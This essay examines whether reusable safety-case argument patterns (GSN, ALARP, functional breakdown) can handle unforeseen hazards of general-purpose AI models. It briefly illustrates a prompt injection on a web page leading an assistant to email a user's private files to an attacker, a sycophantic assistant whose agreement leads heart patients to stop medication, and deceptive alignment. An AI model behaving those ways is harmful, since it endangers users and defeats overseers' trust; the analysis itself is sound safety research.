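# Can fixed argument patterns capture novel hazards of general-purpose AI models?

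## Safety cases, hazards and argument patterns

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or release a piece of software, and a reviewer checks whether the argument holds. Engineers often build safety cases from argument patterns, which are reusable argument structures with blanks for the details of each system. Since about 2024, researchers and AI companies have been working out what a safety case would look like for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks their developers did not specify. The most capable of these are called frontier models. Developers discover some of these models' hazards only after training or release. This raises the question of whether a pattern written in advance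 can deal with a hazard nobody had listed, and whether an argument written from scratch for each system does any better.

Safety cases originated in British industry. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces them to the nuclear sector in the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), dates their formal introduction there to 1965. Offshore operators came under safety case regulations in 1992. The Ministry of Defence also adopted the approach, and by 2014 about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram. Assurance had traditionally meant checking a design against specific rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), recounts that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to assess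 their systems' safety comprehensively. With a safety case, reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

There is little hard evidence that this makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues call the evidence base poor, but add that the research is difficult because companies rarely publish their safety cases and no manager will pay to assure the same system twice for a comparison.

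### How to read a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch for a frontier model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use.

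*Safety Case Patterns*, by Kelly and McDermid, which brought the idea of patterns from software design to safety arguments, gives a small example. The top claim is that a control system is safe. Two claims support it. The first is that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, and the second is that they developed the software with a degree of rigour appropriate to those hazards. One reads downwards, asking at each step whether the lower claims, if true, would establish the upper one. The claim about hazards then splits into one claim for each hazard: that the first has been eliminated, that the second has a yearly probability below one in a million, and that the third has a yearly probability below one in a thousand. The lowest claims rest on evidence such as a fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could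 cause it.

The argument covers only "identified" hazards. The three hazards come from an earlier analysis, which the argument only refers to. If the analysts missed a fourth hazard, the diagram would contain no claim specific to it.

Kelly and McDermid drew the example in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), the work of volunteers from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club. Its main elements are these:

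| Element | What it records | The standard's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A claim | "System X can tolerate single component failures" |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" |
| Context | Information that defines or limits a claim or strategy | "All identified system hazards" |
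| Assumption | A statement left deliberately without support | "All credible hazards have been identified" |

A sixth element, the justification, explains why the author considers a claim or strategy acceptable. Solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context. An assumption attached to a strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it, so the last row of the table matters more than its size suggests. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also warns that writing an argument in GSN does not show that it is true.

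The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the British firm Adelard developed in the same decade. Several frontier AI templates use it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that connects evidence or lower claims to the claim above. A CAE claim corresponds to a GSN goal, and CAE evidence to a GSN solution. The notations differ most in how they represent the argument. GSN lets the author link one goal directly to another without a strategy, while CAE has a separate element for the inference.

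### Hazard, hazardous event and risk

Safety engineers commonly take their vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which was written for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, chlorine stored at a swimming pool is a hazard, and a leak is a hazardous event. The risk depends on how likely it is that a leak injures somebody and how bad the injuries would be. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the hazardous event is close to what AI safety researchers call a threat model.

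In the ISO/IEC guide, "safe" means protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". ISO/IEC note that the public tends to misunderstand the word as meaning protected from all hazards. Read literally, the guide's wording allows a product to count as safe even if it has a serious hazard that nobody has recognised.

In the guide's procedure for finding hazards, the analyst first identifies the likely users, then the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. The analyst then identifies the hazards at each stage of the product's life, estimates the risks and reduces those that are intolerable. Engineers record the results in a list called a hazard log, and often attach to each entry the actions that should reduce its risk.

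### Patterns, templates and bespoke arguments

Long before anyone wrote patterns down, engineers reused safety arguments by copying text from one project's safety case into the next. Kelly and McDermid worried that the new system's context might differ from the old one's, that a critical assumption might no longer hold, and that a faulty argument could spread through several projects without anyone being able to trace it.

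Kelly and McDermid's remedy was to make the reuse explicit. In one of their patterns, the top goal is "{System X} is Safe", and the goal below it, "{Function Y} is safe", is repeated for every safety-related function of the system. Filling in these blanks for a particular system is called instantiation. Besides the diagram, a pattern needs a written description of its purpose and the conditions under which it applies. Without one, they warned, a pattern invites "ignorant and inappropriate use". They meant patterns as guidance for engineers to adapt, not as hard and fast rules.

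"Template" has two meanings. In GSN, a template is a pattern so fully worked out that a table of data can supply everything still missing. Writers on frontier AI usually mean something larger. Lee and colleagues use "template" for a blueprint for constructing a safety case in some domain, and "pattern" for a modular fragment that can go into many different cases. A template in this larger sense may contain several patterns and cover a whole area of risk.

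A bespoke argument has a structure that engineers work out for a single system. In practice, bespoke and pattern-based arguments are not sharply distinct, because an engineer who starts from scratch still remembers the previous safety case. Feakins and colleagues insist that safety arguments depend on context, but they also list argument patterns for large language models as a direction for future research.

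### Three things that may be fixed

Calling an argument "fixed" can mean that its structure, its list of hazards or the evidence it requires is settled in advance, and one of these can be fixed without the others. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives an example of a template for aircraft software. The same structure is used for fuel control software, with two hazards (fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion), and brake control software, with three (runway excursion, runway overrun and a fire from overheated brakes). If an engineer finds a fourth braking hazard, they can add a row to the table of hazards without changing the structure.

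A hazard list can also be fixed while the arguments are bespoke, as when a company checks each new model against the same short list of dangerous capabilities but writes a fresh argument every time. Some product standards fix both the hazard list and the evidence. The drafting committee itself assesses the risk from specific, known hazards, and manufacturers then show that they comply with the standard.

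Much of the disagreement over patterns comes from treating these as the same thing. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments for AI into hard standards, and write that safety cases "are not templates which are thereafter hardened into rules". That is a good objection to fixing what evidence every developer must produce. It applies much less to the library of patterns that Lee and colleagues propose, where the developer supplies the claims and evidence and revises them as the model changes. Defenders of patterns can make the opposite mistake. A blank can hold any hazard, but this shows only that a fixed structure has room for new entries, and somebody still has to find the hazard.

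### Three degrees of novelty

Some unexpected hazards are also more surprising than others. Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model with a hazard list that includes "the model gives a user instructions for making a poison".

A *new route* is an unforeseen way for a listed hazard to occur. For example, a user uploads a spreadsheet of reaction conditions and asks the model to correct the mistakes in it. The developer's filters scan only written questions and answers, so they miss the exchange, and the user gets a working recipe.

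A *new hazard* is an unlisted hazard that leads to a foreseen kind of harm. For example, suppose a warehouse puts the model in charge of its shelving plan, the model places bleach beside acid, and fumes from a spill poison two workers. The developer had foreseen poisoning, but not that a shelving plan could cause it.

A *new kind of harm* is one that nobody considered. It might involve no injury or property damage. For example, if most employers in a city started using the model to write job references, the references would all read alike, and people would stop believing any job reference.

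Each of these affects a different part of the safety case. In the spreadsheet example, the case already contains a claim about poison instructions, but the evidence for that claim fails. No existing claim covers the warehouse accident, so somebody has to add a branch. The problem with references affects the top claim itself, because the meaning of "safe" there leaves it out. Guide 51's definition of harm would exclude it too.

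The boundaries depend on how broadly the developer worded the entries in the list. If the entry had been "the model contributes to a poisoning", the warehouse accident would count as a new route. Vague entries make a list look more complete but give engineers less to test.

### Why general-purpose models strain hazard identification

In conventional engineering, a specification sets out what each component should do, and the analyst asks how each could fail and what would follow. A general-purpose model has no complete specification. Its developer trains it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and Lee and colleagues point out that nobody engineers the resulting behaviour line by line.

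General-purpose models also have open-ended uses, which is a problem for a procedure that begins with users and intended use. Buhl and colleagues expect most frontier safety cases to cover widespread deployment, with many users free to ask for whatever they like. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and address narrow systems. They describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

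Knowledge of the hazards may also be split between companies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional robot maker that wants a frontier model to write its product code. The robot maker knows its robots and the people working beside them, and the model's developer knows the model. A safety case for the model alone would help customers build their own safety cases, but Barrett and colleagues note that developers do not currently provide one.

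Another difference is timing. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training. Weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads, came to light only under conditions resembling real use. Discovery continues after release, because developers retrain models and connect them to new tools. A business that builds on another company's model may not be told of these changes. Lee and colleagues grant that conventional safety cases already cope with probabilistic risk, human operators and systems that drift in service. In their view, the difference lies in where and when the uncertainty arises. Engineers freeze aircraft software once it is certified, but developers keep changing general-purpose models.

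Some argue that patterns preserve good practice and that developers can apply them quickly to each new model. Others argue that engineers must work out the safety argument for each system and context.

Speed has risks as well as benefits. Barrett and colleagues warn that time pressure and AI-generated documents can produce a safety case that reads coherently but that no decision-maker really understands. Experience from older industries is inconclusive. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of engineers reusing patterns, particularly between organisations, and attributed this mainly to how few people publish their experiences.

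## What an argument pattern proves and what it assumes

Copying old safety arguments could spread mistakes, and Kelly and McDermid thought it was also a haphazard way to reuse good arguments. Engineers overlooked arguments they could have reused, managers could not plan for reuse, and nobody had a way to record best practice.

Kelly and McDermid took their remedy, the pattern, from software designers, who had taken it from the architect Christopher Alexander. Alexander tried to write down what makes people enjoy living or working in a place. One such pattern says that a good courtyard has people walking through it, something to look at from the seat and a view out. A courtyard with three solid walls and no second exit is bad because nobody has a reason to go in. The architect still decides details such as where to put the fountain, and Kelly and McDermid meant argument patterns to leave engineers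 the same freedom.

A safety argument pattern's history of use is better evidence that reviewers accept the argument than that it leaves nothing out. Kelly and McDermid wanted patterns to capture "successful" arguments, by which they meant correct, comprehensive and convincing ones, and they counted successful approaches to certification among the things worth recording. An engineer learns fairly quickly whether an argument convinced the regulator, but may learn whether it was comprehensive only after an accident, if ever.

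### The ALARP pattern

Kelly and McDermid's fully documented example applies a principle underlying British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Feakins and colleagues explain that whoever is responsible for a risk may accept it once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

The top goal, G1, is that the engineers have addressed the system's hazards in accordance with this principle. Before arguing for G1, the engineers fill in five items of context. C1 is the list of identified hazards, with the risk each poses. C2, C3 and C4 define intolerable, tolerable and negligible risk, and C5 defines when an expense is disproportionate. The argument then has a branch for each level of risk.

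The branch for intolerable risks begins with G2, the claim that the system has none. If the engineers never identified an intolerable risk, they need only cite the hazard log as evidence (Sn1). Otherwise they must claim that they have dealt with the risk of each intolerable hazard (G5). They can support this by showing that they eliminated the hazard (G6) or reduced its risk to a tolerable level (G7) or a negligible one (G9).

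A hazard whose risk is now tolerable moves to the branch under G3, the claim that all tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Each hazard in this branch has its own goal (G8), supported by three claims: the hazard is necessarily present because it comes with some benefit (G10), the engineers have taken measures to reduce its risk (G11), and reducing the risk further would require disproportionate expense (G12).

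The last branch begins with G4, the claim that all remaining hazards pose negligible risk. The engineers must support this claim for each of these hazards (G9), probably by estimating how likely it is to occur.

A note on the diagram limits G4 to hazards from the C1 list that meet the definition of negligible, so G4 is not a catch-all. The hazard log is also weaker evidence for G2 than it may seem, because it shows only that nobody recorded an intolerable risk. A team could cite such a log whether it had searched for an afternoon or a year.

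Kelly and McDermid describe the pattern as arguing that "identified risks" have been sufficiently addressed. But they also describe C1 as identifying "all system hazards", and nothing in the diagram supports the word "all". The pitfalls they list are definitions that miss some level of risk, definitions that are hard to apply to the hazard list, and disagreement about when to stop reducing a risk. They do not mention hazards missing from the hazard list.

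### The functional breakdown pattern

An engineer can also divide the argument by what the system does. In Kelly and McDermid's functional breakdown pattern, the claim that the system is safe (G1) rests on an argument over its safety-related functions (S1), with one goal (G2) for each function listed in the context (C1). The engineer must also show either that interactions between functions are not hazardous (G3) or that the functions are independent and do not interact (G4).

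The claim about interactions covers hazards that a function-by-function check would miss. In a car, cruise control and automatic braking may each be safe alone, but the car could still crash if one accelerates while the other brakes. Similarly, an assistant built on a general-purpose model might read web pages and send email, which are each fairly harmless alone. But a prompt injection on a web page could make the assistant email the user's private files to an attacker.

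The pattern therefore requires engineers to look for a type of hazard without naming any particular one, so a fixed structure can prompt discovery. But engineers must still list all of the system's functions and then check the combinations, and twenty functions can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Kelly and McDermid suggest drawing up the list with a functional hazard analysis. That is practical for a brake system with a specification, but users of a general-purpose assistant keep finding new functions for it.

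### The high-level software pattern

These two patterns leave the completeness of their lists implicit, but Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* includes it in the diagram.

Their high-level pattern starts from the goal that "{software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}". Context elements describe the software, the system and the operating conditions. The next goal is that the software's contribution to the system's hazards is acceptable, which the engineer argues one hazard at a time. An explicit assumption in this part of the argument is that all "system hazards have been correctly identified".

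Under each hazard, the engineer lists the ways the software could contribute to it and claims that each is acceptably managed. Hawkins and Kelly are stricter about this list, making its completeness a goal that the engineer must support with a separate argument. If the entries came from a fault tree, for example, that argument would explain why the fault tree analysis was rigorous and suitable.

Hawkins and Kelly treat the two lists differently because only an analysis of the whole system can identify system hazards, so that task falls outside the software argument. They accept the assumption as long as somebody demonstrates it at system level. Elsewhere in the catalogue, they warn that replacing comparable goals with assumptions would "significantly reduce the assurance achieved".

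The maker of a brake controller can leave system-level analysis to the car manufacturer. This works less well for a general-purpose assistant. If a developer offers the assistant directly to the public, no other company is responsible for the whole system, so the developer must do the system-level analysis or leave unsupported the assumption that it has been done. If another business builds the model into a product, that business can analyse the product but may know little about the model.

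A new route to a listed hazard would falsify this pattern's goal about the software's contributions. A new hazard would falsify its assumption about system hazards, but a new kind of harm would falsify neither the goal nor the assumption.

### Weaver's catalogue

Hawkins and Kelly were partly reacting to a catalogue of software argument patterns in Weaver's 2003 doctoral thesis at York. Weaver designed the patterns to fit together into one argument. The Safety Critical Systems Club still lists them online. In one pattern, the engineer classifies each hazardous software failure as omission (the software fails to do something), commission (it does something it should not), early, late or value (it produces the wrong value). Engineers use other patterns to argue that the failure is absent from a component or that another component can handle it.

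Hawkins and Kelly objected that these patterns concentrate on mitigating known failure modes. They also found the structure too rigid, with little room for the alternative strategies that novel technologies might need.

Weaver's five types can still help people find failures. For instance, an engineer applying them to an assistant would have to consider what happens if the assistant omits a warning. But almost anything harmful an assistant might write could count as a wrong value, so that category narrows the search very little.

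Hawkins and Kelly's own catalogue, which they tried out in case studies, is more flexible. Some of its goals are optional. Engineers can add one of these at any level of the software's design to claim that they have managed the hazardous failures that could arise at that level. To support the claim, they must show that they identified those failures adequately, so the argument covers the search for failures wherever they include this goal. The list of system hazards at the top is still an assumption.

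### A worked example with a fifth hazard

Suppose a developer uses the ALARP pattern for a general-purpose assistant and measures risk in expected deaths per year across all users. A risk above 1 is intolerable, one below 0.01 is negligible, and anything between is tolerable. The developer lists four hazards. All the figures are invented.

| Listed hazard | Risk before measures | Risk after measures | Goals to support |
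| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant gives instructions for making a poison | 2 | 0.05 | G5, G7, G8, G10, G11, G12 |
| The assistant states the wrong dose of a medicine | 0.9 | 0.3 | G8, G10, G11, G12 |
| The assistant writes faulty code for a clinic, and an urgent referral goes missing | 0.2 | 0.1 | G8, G10, G11, G12 |
| The assistant gives the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy | 0.002 | 0.002 | G9 |

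The poison hazard takes the most work. The developer trains the assistant to refuse such requests and adds a filter, which reduces the risk to a tolerable level (G7). For G10, the developer argues that the chemistry knowledge behind the hazard also helps students and pharmacists. Test results for the filter support G11. For G12, a cost estimate shows that having chemists read every chemistry conversation would be disproportionately expensive. The developer does similar work for the other hazards, and a reviewer who checks each goal finds nothing wrong.

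Now suppose the assistant tends to agree with whatever users tell it. Some users with heart disease suspect that their tablets are poisoning them. The assistant agrees, they stop taking the tablets, and in an average year three of them die. The entry about wrong doses does not cover this, because the assistant never mentions a dose.

Every goal still has the support that the pattern requires. But G1 is false because the developer has not addressed this hazard, and G2 is false because an intolerable risk is present. If "system hazards" in G1 meant only the hazards listed in C1, G1 would be true, but it would no longer show whether the assistant is safe to release.

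Once somebody reports the deaths, the developer can add a fifth row and work through the same goals. Until then, the argument gives the developer no reason to look.

### The completeness premise

The gap is easy to state formally. Let H be the set of all hazards that matter when people use the assistant, and let L be the developer's list. Write C(h) for the claim that hazard h is under control. If the developer fills in the pattern correctly and the evidence is sound, the argument establishes:

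C(h) for every h in L.

Safety requires:

C(h) for every h in H.

The second statement follows from the first if L includes every hazard in H (H ⊆ L), which is the completeness premise. L can also include entries that are not in H, because listing a hazard that could never occur wastes effort but does not make the argument invalid.

Whether a safety case has to include this premise depends on what the links between claims mean. In some early interpretations, a link meant only that the author had divided a claim into parts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, recommends that every step eventually become deductive, so that the lower claims entail the upper one. In its software testing example, an engineer who argues that a testing process is sound because it meets three conditions must also claim that nothing else threatens its soundness, and must support that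 claim with evidence much like a hazard analysis. Early in a project, when that evidence may not exist yet, a software tool could attach an unsupported claim reading "something missing here" as a reminder. In the ALARP pattern, that reminder would belong next to C1.

A developer who cannot show that the list is complete might still be able to limit the risk from whatever is missing. Let r(h) be the expected number of deaths per year from hazard h, with each death counted under only one hazard. The total risk is then:

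R = (sum of r(h) for hazards in L) + (sum of r(h) for hazards in H but not in L).

In the example, the listed hazards contribute 0.452 deaths per year and the unlisted one contributes 3. The filled-in pattern supports only the figure of 0.452. If the developer could show that all unlisted hazards together caused at most 0.1 deaths per year, it could show that the total was at most 0.552 without naming them.

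Sometimes a system's limits bound the harms it can cause. A train door, for example, can crush or trap people but cannot give them medical advice. For AI models, the closest equivalent is an inability argument, the argument that a model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question.

Experience can provide a bound too, but only a loose one. If N independent and representative conversations pass without a death from an unlisted hazard, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of such deaths is below about 3/N. Three million such conversations would put the bound at about one death per million. If users have a billion conversations a year, that still allows up to a thousand deaths a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1 deaths a year would take about 30 billion conversations, or thirty years of use. Somebody would also have to notice each death and trace it to the assistant, and the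 assistant would have to stay the same throughout.

### How far a rigorous search can go

Nobody has a copy of H, so an engineer cannot compare L with it directly and can only argue that the search that produced L was thorough. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, offer a pattern for arguing from the details of such a search.

The pattern draws on three methods. Fault tree analysis works back from an unwanted event to its causes, while failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the failure of a part and works out the consequences. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) maps who or what controls each process and examines how a control action could be unsafe. For each hazard, the engineers trace the chain of causes and show which design change breaks it.

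Gleirscher and Carlan demonstrate this on a train door, using the first two methods. One unwanted event is that the train departs with its doors open. The fault tree shows that this could happen if an optical encoder and some infrared sensors are faulty at the same time, so the engineers specify more robust sensors. In the FMEA, the engineers consider a controller that miscalculates the door's position, and they add fault detection.

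An argument like this supports the completeness premise. If engineers search in both directions and stop finding anything new, a reviewer has some reason to think that few hazards remain. That reason is weaker if both searches start from the same understanding of the system. In the train example, the unwanted events came from safety requirements, which came from an earlier analysis of the whole train. A hazard missing from that analysis could also be missing from the fault trees.

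Gleirscher and Carlan also limit their pattern to single-point failures and hazardous events at system level, which they call "a large subclass of identifiable and important hazards". For simplicity, they leave out failures that share a common cause. They tried an early version with 18 master's students, and four of the six groups built an argument with it directly. This is modest evidence that people can use the pattern, but it does not show whether the students overlooked any hazards.

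A general-purpose assistant is harder to search for hazards than a train door. An FMEA requires parts whose failures an engineer can describe, and a language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, none of which has a specified job of its own. STPA looks more promising, because an analyst could draw the assistant, the patient and the doctor and consider what happens if the assistant agrees when it should not. This might well uncover the fifth hazard, but only if the analyst thought to include a heart patient.

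*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Workshop participants can find important hazards, but without a defined method, a reviewer has little basis for judging what they might have missed.

Even an excellent search cannot prove that H ⊆ L. Rushby, in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, writes that full knowledge of a system's safety would require omniscience, so people have to settle for well-justified belief. To justify that belief, he proposes that engineers should deal with every doubt so thoroughly that no new information would change their verdict or, more realistically, that they cannot imagine any information that would. The developer in the example could pass the realistic version because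 nobody on the team had imagined the heart patients. Engineers can write doubts into a safety case as "defeaters", but only doubts that somebody has thought of.

### What NASA's formal theory can check

Software can check part of an argument automatically. Denney and Pai (2015) worked out how in a NASA report also called *Safety Case Patterns*. They define a pattern as a kind of graph whose nodes are goals, strategies, evidence and so on, and whose links specify how often a branch may repeat and how many options the engineer may choose. A pattern's meaning is the set of arguments engineers can produce from it by filling in blanks, choosing options, repeating branches and unrolling loops.

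The theory requires that a pattern contain no loop without an exit, and that any repeated branch contain a blank so that data can distinguish the copies. No node in the finished argument may have more than one parent. The table of data must also fit the pattern, with values of the right type and number and every entry connected to one above it. Denney and Pai sketch a proof that, under these conditions, their algorithm always produces a well-formed part of a valid instance, and a complete instance if the table is "full". They built the algorithm into AdvoCATE, a NASA tool.

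"Full" here means only that the data reach the end of every branch they start. One of Denney and Pai's patterns creates one top-level claim for each main hazard in a hazard table. A complete table with four hazards or with five would produce a valid instance. The theorem does not establish which table describes the real assistant, because the set H does not appear in it.

Denney and Pai leave it to engineers to choose suitable patterns, look for fallacies and decide what evidence the claims need. They expect automation to give engineers more time for this, and they point out that a small pattern is easier to inspect than the large argument it generates. Both would help a developer who has to redo a safety case for every new model. They also suggest linking patterns to an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field, so that software can check whether an argument breaks the field's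 rules. Such a check might reveal that a table lacks a familiar type of hazard, but only if someone has already added that type to the ontology.

### The case against fixed patterns

The objection to using fixed patterns for general-purpose models rests on three premises:

1. A pattern covers only what its blanks range over.
2. Engineers fill the blanks from a list that they drew up beforehand.
3. Important hazards of general-purpose models are missing from such lists.

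If all three are true, a developer can fill in a pattern perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

The claim about blanks is true of the branches that repeat for each hazard, but patterns can contain other goals. The functional breakdown pattern has a goal about interactions, and Hawkins and Kelly's pattern has one about the completeness of the software's contributions. A pattern's author could also add a goal that the hazard list is complete. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because writing down such a goal does not provide the evidence for it.

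Defenders can also object that engineers can update the hazard list whenever they learn something. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should develop throughout a system's life. Gleirscher and Carlan note that engineers can work through their STPA argument starting from the causes found in an earlier accident investigation. Still, Kelly and McDermid's instructions for the ALARP pattern begin with filling in the hazard list and the definitions. When developers decide whether to release a model, the argument covers only the hazards known by then. Patterns designed for updating would shorten the delay between discovering a hazard and adding it to the argument.

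Analyzing argument patterns provides only indirect evidence about whether developers' hazard lists omit important hazards. Lee and colleagues reviewed existing safety case patterns and found that they concentrated on traditional software and machine learning. The patterns did not cover emerging capabilities, systems that keep changing, or tasks with no known correct answer to check the model against. New patterns could fill this gap, and its existence does not prove that the developers' hazard lists have the same gap.

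Feakins and colleagues consider it unclear which hazardous events a safety case for a frontier model should identify. They note that some definitions leave out sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even though it can amplify bias or cause psychological harm. In an influential framework, Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether training a model towards the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches that level, and who should decide.

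These exclusions may be deliberate. Researchers know about sycophancy, and a safety case about catastrophes may reasonably set it aside if the top claim is equally narrow. But if a developer leaves out every harm below a thousand deaths and then claims that the model is "safe", the omission matters as much as if nobody had known about those harms.

So the objection succeeds against anyone who treats a filled-in pattern as sufficient proof of safety. It does not show that developers should write bespoke arguments instead, because those need the completeness premise too. For example, Feakins and colleagues, who emphasise context-specific arguments, present a case whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this goal by addressing two hazardous events: the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and deceptive alignment,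 in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, they argue from controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They acknowledge that these are two of many possible hazardous events. Two are enough for an illustration, but to establish the top goal they would have to add the others or show that the others could not cause a catastrophe.

An engineer could try to avoid the problem by arguing directly for a limit on the system's total risk, without listing hazards. But that argument would need the same evidence whether it was bespoke or came from a pattern.

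To show that bespoke arguments do better, critics need the further premise that people who write them find more of the hazards in H. This might be true if starting from a blank page makes engineers study the system more closely. But engineers might find more hazards with a pattern if it reminds them to consider something they would have forgotten, such as interactions between functions. We can't deduce which effect is larger, and for a long time few people tried to measure it. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of research on safety patterns that focused on the previous two decades, found a lack of work on how patterns improve claims about system safety.

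## Trials of argument patterns and of hazard identification methods

Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues at York tried their software pattern catalogue on two real products and described the trials in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (2011). They wanted to know whether software teams would find the patterns easy to use, whether the patterns would suit any safety-critical software, whether the arguments would stay focused on how software contributes to hazards, and whether reviewers could easily judge the resulting arguments. They did not set out to test whether patterns help anyone find a missing hazard, but the trials provide a little evidence about that.

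### The York trials

BAE Systems adapted an all-terrain vehicle, the Wildcat, to drive itself along a route of GPS points. When the vehicle loses the GPS signal, for instance in a tunnel, it estimates its position from its motion sensors. The error in this estimate grows while the signal is missing, and the vehicle could eventually hit an object it had planned to avoid.

Researchers who had never used the patterns and had limited experience of safety cases wrote part of a safety argument for this prototype. They started from a completed hazard analysis and covered only one aspect of one hazard, a collision with an object after the vehicle loses GPS. The trial therefore could not show whether the patterns would have led them to a hazard that the analysis had missed.

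Filling in the patterns did expose a gap at a lower level. The patterns required the researchers to state how the software could contribute to the collision, and nobody had done so. The existing requirement was for the vehicle to keep to its last good path until the GPS signal returned. It mentioned neither the hazard nor the software, and designers could have met it with hardware, software or both. The researchers rewrote it as a failure in which the software does not plan a safe path when the vehicle loses GPS. From this they could derive software requirements, such as stopping the vehicle after 30 seconds without a signal.

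Stopping creates other hazards, because enemy forces could capture the vehicle or it could lose contact with the drone that accompanies it. The researchers listed both in their requirements table, in a column for hazards that a design decision introduces. That column is not part of the patterns, but a pattern could easily include one like it. Engineers would then have to look for new hazards each time they changed the design.

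The other product was safety-critical aircraft software, still early in development. One component, the Controller, runs the system, and another, the Safety Monitor, blocks any output that would violate a list of safety properties. The patterns require direct evidence, at every level of the design, that the software satisfies these properties. The planned tests of the whole system would check the properties, but the planned tests of individual units of code fell short because they would only check each unit against its design specification. If the specification left out a safety property, a unit could pass every test and still be unsafe.

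The trial also showed that the developers had looked for new ways the software could fail only at the architecture level, and not very systematically. To complete the patterns, they would have to repeat the search at the other levels. This is the clearest sign in either trial that a pattern can prompt people to look for failures nobody has listed. However, these failures would mostly be new causes of known hazards, because the safety properties came from a preliminary hazard analysis. Hawkins and colleagues do not report whether a further search found any such failures.

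They conclude that the patterns are fairly easy to understand, although the newcomers on the vehicle project found it confusing at first to separate the software's contribution from the requirements on the whole system. They also recommend clearer instructions, particularly for large systems. We can conclude little more than that engineers can use the patterns and will notice some gaps when they do, because the group that developed the patterns also judged the results and had no comparison team working without them. An experienced engineer might have noticed the same gaps without the patterns.

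### Safety cases in nine hospitals

Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied a larger group of beginners. Between 2011 and 2016, clinical teams at nine British hospital sites wrote safety cases for parts of patient care, such as the handover from daytime to out-of-hours staff. The researchers carried out 143 interviews and analysed the 13 safety cases that the teams completed. The programme prescribed tools for finding hazards and an outline for the document, which gave the teams less structure than an argument pattern would.

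Compiling the cases revealed some hidden hazards. One participant said that even after years in a hospital "there's still things you didn't realise actually went on". Eleven of the cases gave a total number of hazards, which ranged from 5 to 99 with a median of 22.

The preparation probably deserves most of the credit for these discoveries, because the teams made them while mapping the process of care and asking staff how they really worked, before they had much of an argument to write. A hospital could do this mapping and questioning without a safety case, and one senior leader struggled to see how a safety case differed from the hospital's existing risk register.

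The arguments were weaker than the analysis. None of the 13 cases could claim unambiguously that the care it covered was safe, and some teams listed their activities instead of making a safety claim. One team reported 99 ways its process could fail and called for a radical redesign. Its document did not show that the system was safe, but it worked rather well as a search for hazards. A team that felt obliged to complete a standard argument ending in "the system is safe" might have been less frank.

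Finding a hazard did not always lead to its removal. Some problems, such as short staffing, were beyond the control of the clinicians and even the hospital's board. Leaders also had to weigh possible harms against problems that had already injured patients. One leader compared this to local councils that wait for a death before they pay for a road crossing.

### Benefits that few people have tested

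Neither study compares arguments written with a pattern to arguments written without one. Researchers could do this by asking a group of engineers to analyse the same system, giving only half of them a pattern, and counting the hazards that each argument covers.

Habli and colleagues say the benefits of safety cases in general remain largely untested, partly because of a lack of control studies. They discuss a 2017 review for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, which collected seven claims about those benefits. One was that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. But the review relied on interviews with practitioners about their own experience, and on literature with very little systematic evidence. Habli and colleagues dismiss reports of successful large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

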